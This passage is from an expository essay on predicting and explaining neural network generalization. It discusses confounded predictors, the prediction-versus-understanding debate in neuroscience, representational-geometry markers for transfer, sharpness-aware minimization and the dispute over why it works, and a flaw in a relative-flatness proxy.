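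A predictor's accuracy on held-out networks can't rule out a confounder, because networks from the same population will show the same association. Testing on a different kind of network is better, since the association may fail there, as sharpness's association with generalization did in fine-tuned models. Even if the association holds, the new networks may share the same confounder.

Models of brain activity can also predict well while describing the wrong mechanism. Researchers sometimes fit a flexible model to recordings of spikes, the electrical pulses of neurons, and interpret the fitted model as a biological mechanism. In simulations with a known mechanism, the fitting procedure usually finds the right shape first and then adds features that don't exist. These features hardly affect predictions of new data, so the model that predicts best may be wrong. A feature is more trustworthy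 if it reappears in models of the same complexity fitted to separate samples. The margin regressions from 2018 would do badly on a stricter version of this check, since most of their coefficients changed sign between populations.

An accurate predictor can help developers choose and design networks even if it doesn't explain why they generalize. A developer who has already trained 20 networks and wants the best one needs only a correct ranking. For a new design, the developer can treat the predictor's forecast as a suggestion, train the suggested network and measure its test error. That experiment shows what the change does, whether or not anyone can explain it. But a predictor's accuracy alone doesn't justify skipping the experiment.

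### Between a test set and a general theory

Dziugaite and colleagues regard any systematic rule for predicting generalization as a theory that experiments can test, whether a person invented the rule or a computer learned it.

The test set and the VC dimension are opposite extremes among ways to predict a network's error. A test set gives a precise estimate, but the calculation depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. Knowing that one network has 10% error gives no reason to expect any particular error from a network with another layer. The VC dimension depends only on the type of network. In a theory based on it, a network succeeds because it fits the training data, whatever the source of that data. But the theory's bounds are vacuous for networks of realistic size, and its predictions about the effects of width and depth are wrong.

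Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a satisfactory theory must lie between these extremes. It has to use some properties of the data or the training algorithm, but it should give up some precision to depend on fewer irrelevant details. They may prefer one measure over another that is about equally precise if it requires less information about the network.

The trade-off is between precision and generality, not between prediction and explanation. The VC dimension is general but imprecise, and it is also a poor explanation for deep networks. The calculation for very wide networks has a narrower scope, but it predicts test error closely and gives a reason for it. In the bracket experiment, attention heads with a known meaning predicted a network's rule almost as well as fitted attention statistics did. Accuracy and explanation can therefore go together, though how often they do is still an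 open question.

### A lasting trade-off in neuroscience

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that there is a lasting trade-off between prediction and understanding in one branch of brain research, the modeling of what neurons compute. Some of these models help paralyzed people steer a cursor or a robotic arm.

An early model from 1986 assumes that each neuron in the motor cortex fires most strongly for one preferred direction of movement. It estimates the intended movement by adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron fires. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, the intended movement is down and somewhat to the left. Anyone can see this without a calculation, which is roughly the test of intelligibility that Chirimuuta adopts from the philosopher Henk de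 Regt. The model also falsely assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread.

Neural networks now decode intended movements from neural firing faster and more accurately than earlier methods, but their builders can't describe in words how the firing relates to movement. Models of vision have also become more accurate and harder to describe. Simple models predict how neurons respond to dots and bars of light but fail on natural scenes. Convolutional networks predict responses to natural scenes fairly well, even when trained only on responses to visual noise.

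Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to remain even if researchers learn to write out the function inside such a network. The equation would have so many nonlinear terms that nobody could see what changing one would do. She expects the trade-off where simple functions approximate a system poorly and where scientists want predictions outside controlled conditions, but she does not claim that it holds throughout science.

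Her case also depends on the disputed view that a simplified and partly false model can provide understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires true beliefs could reply that the early models were only easier to grasp.

In some research on generalization, the more accurate predictor is also harder to interpret. In the Small CNN Zoo, decision trees predicted accuracy much better than a nearly linear formula that used the same weight statistics. The margin regressions fit this pattern less well, because they were linear and accurate but had coefficients that nobody could interpret. A simple formula is not enough for understanding if its terms have no stable meaning. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over neuroscientists, since they can retrain the same network as often as they like with one thing changed. This is a reason to expect the trade-off to be less permanent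 for neural networks, though not proof that it will be.

### Markers before mechanisms

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) accept that predictors often lack an explanation and treat this as a normal stage of research. They compare predictors with medical markers such as cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. Their poster on the same work contrasts a "model-first" approach, which derives predictions from a mechanism, with a "marker-first" approach, which looks for measurements that track behavior. Markers reveal regularities that need explaining, and the resulting theories suggest better markers.

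Chou and colleagues wanted to forecast how well a network's representations would transfer to new classes. They measured transfer by freezing the network and training a new linear classifier on its representations. Their markers describe the cloud of points that the network's last hidden layer produces for pictures of one class. Effective dimension measures roughly how many directions the cloud extends in, with more weight on the points that matter for separating classes. Effective utility is low when the network has compressed the cloud too much. For five architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95.

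They then studied 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They forecast which set would transfer better to nine other datasets, including pictures of flowers, cars and aircraft. In the published table, the markers gave a clear forecast for 14 architectures. The first row below is their result, and the other two follow from the accuracies in the published table.

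| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 of 126 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 of 126 (32%) |

(Chou and colleagues give 37% for ImageNet accuracy, which matches 67 correct choices of 180 and so probably covers all 20 architectures.)

The markers did much better than ImageNet accuracy, but only a little better than always choosing the older weights, because they chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. PyTorch's newer weights come from different training recipes, and a recipe might both compress the clouds and harm transfer without the compression causing the harm. For the one architecture where the markers favored the newer weights, they were right on eight of nine datasets, which is encouraging. But for the two largest vision transformers, they were right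 in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

The markers are also useful only under some conditions. On corrupted versions of familiar pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize poorly, so raising the dimension would be bad advice without further conditions. Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to trained networks with similar accuracy and leave causes and interventions to future work.

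The medical parallel is a good reason to look for markers early, but a weaker one for acting on them. We know that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes because trials lowered it in some patients and not in others, and a more accurate forecast of strokes could not have replaced those trials. Among markers of generalization, sharpness has come closest to this kind of test, because researchers developed a training method that reduces it.

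### Sharpness as a training target

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, took part of their motivation from the 2019 comparison of 40 measures, on which two of the four had worked. Their method, known as SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low training loss. It tries to minimize

largest value of L(w + ε), where the length of ε is at most ρ

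As before, L is the training loss and w is the list of weights; ε is a change to the weights, and ρ is the size of the neighborhood.

Suppose two solutions both have a training loss of zero, but one is sharp and the other is flat. The loss can rise to 50d² at a small distance d from the sharp solution, and to 0.5d² at the same distance from the flat one. The ordinary training objective does not favor either. With ρ = 0.05, the quantity above is 0.125 for the sharp solution and 0.00125 for the flat one, so SAM favors the flat one.

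Searching the whole neighborhood would take too long, so each update uses a shortcut:

1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction, to a point where the loss is probably close to its worst nearby value.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
4. Return to the original weights and use the new gradient to update them.

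Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one. In the CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data, and used whichever of its results was better. The table shows the lowest test error they report for each combination of method, network and dataset.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
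| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

The gain from SAM is small for the PyramidNet, which already had strong regularization. It is much larger when some training labels are wrong. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly altered, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

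These experiments are interventions, so they are better evidence about design than any ranking of finished networks. SAM also reduced the curvature of the loss, as intended. In one wide ResNet, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it. But SAM changes the whole course of training, so the experiments don't show that the lower curvature produced the lower error.

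### The dispute over why it works

The exact gradient of the objective in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) includes a term for how the worst nearby point shifts as the weights change. In the original experiments, Foret and colleagues left this term out to save computation, and when they put it back in an early test, performance got worse. If SAM worked only by minimizing its objective, a more exact gradient should not have hurt performance.

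The other puzzle is that networks generalized better when SAM found a separate worst nearby point for each small group of examples, even though the theorem behind SAM considers the whole training set. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted the generalization gap better on the two public sets from the 2020 contest. SAM may therefore reduce a useful kind of sharpness that differs from the one in the theorem.

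*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* examined the question on a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a string of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two entries. The table compares four two-layer networks, with results from proofs in the middle column and results from training with a form of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in the right-hand column.

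| Network | All of the flattest solutions generalize | SAM generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

With biases, a network can simply memorize the training data by using a separate hidden neuron for each example. It then fails on every new input, even though no network that fits the data is flatter, so flatness can't guarantee generalization in this architecture. The last row is more surprising. Some of the flattest networks with layer normalization generalize badly, but SAM found one that generalizes well, so flatness alone can't explain SAM's success.

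*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves related results for convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys. A sharpness-aware version of gradient descent reaches a flat minimum, but in some of these problems its solution generalizes worse than that of plain gradient descent. SAM may end at a minimum that is not flat. These are constructed cases and don't contradict the measured gains on photographs, but they show that seeking flatness does not always improve generalization.

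*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that SAM led to wider minima and modest gains in accuracy, but that these gains seemed to differ in kind from those that more training data brings. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams propose judging sharpness relative to how complicated a function the network has learned, instead of always preferring flat solutions. SAM is useful even if this dispute is never settled. The sharpness rankings motivated this change to training, and direct tests showed that it often helps.

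### Scaling laws as a comparison

Scaling laws also guide design, although why they hold is not settled. Developers train language models of several sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve to the resulting losses, and use it to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. The curve is usually a power law. For example, if the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then ten times as much computation lowers that part by about 11%. Theorists have derived power laws in special cases, such as the one for diffusion models, but have not agreed on why they are so widespread. The curves are useful for planning because developers varied size and data deliberately and recorded the results. They are less reliable far beyond the tested sizes or with a different training procedure.

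### When training targets the measure itself

A measure that works well on ordinary networks may stop working when networks are trained to change it. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested this for two properties that often accompany good generalization, neural collapse and relative flatness. In neural collapse, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread evenly apart. Relative flatness is a measure of flatness that doesn't change when weights are rescaled between neurons.

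Han and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that rewarded loose, overlapping clusters. The clusters became much looser, but accuracy hardly changed. The winning entry in the 2020 contest relied partly on a similar measure of how tightly classes cluster. Tight clusters may help identify networks that generalize well, but in this experiment the network generalized about as well without them.

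Flatness gave a different result. When an extra term rewarded sharp solutions throughout training, held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% at best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 38% instead of 43%. Accuracy recovered when Han and colleagues removed the term partway through training and applied standard regularization. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization, but noted that encouraging it brings little improvement. They suggested that it may be more useful for diagnosis than as a training target.

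Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a problem with this experiment. To save computation, Han and colleagues had used an upper limit on relative flatness in place of the exact quantity. For one example, it is

(sum of squared last-layer weights) × (squared length of the representation) × (1 − sum of squared class probabilities)

The predictions depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding the same amount to every class's weights doesn't change the predictions. Suppose a classifier has one input and three classes, with weights 1, 0 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. Adding 10 to each weight gives 11, 10 and 9, whose squares add up to 302. This multiplies the formula's value by 151 but doesn't change the classifier's predictions or its exact relative flatness.

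Training that rewards a high value can raise that value by enlarging the part that all classes' weights share. In five CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo limited the rest of the formula but not this shared part, which was growing out of control by the fourth pass through the data.

The flaw also affects what a network learns. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted the weights of one network in each pair until the formula's value was 100 times as high. After one training step with the extra term, the predictions differed in every pair. When Opazo removed the common part from the formula, the predictions within each pair stayed identical. Opazo deliberately made the shift extreme. In ordinary ResNets, the common part initially raised the value by only 10% to 12%.

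Opazo confirmed that adding a term that rewards a high value lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the affected networks were 10.6 points less accurate on average, and they recovered after the term was removed and the optimizer settings changed as planned. But the term changes more than flatness, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that flatness is necessary. Experiments with the corrected formula did not settle the question either. In another test, Opazo kept the formula's value about 100 times as high in one of two otherwise identical networks throughout training, without rewarding it. In all five such pairs, both networks began to generalize at the same step.

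Lee and colleagues' Neural Complexity partly guards against this kind of failure, because they kept refitting the predictor to the true gaps. If the penalty had fallen while the gap stayed the same, the new data would have revealed the error. But refitting requires labelled held-out examples throughout, so the method doesn't save any labels.
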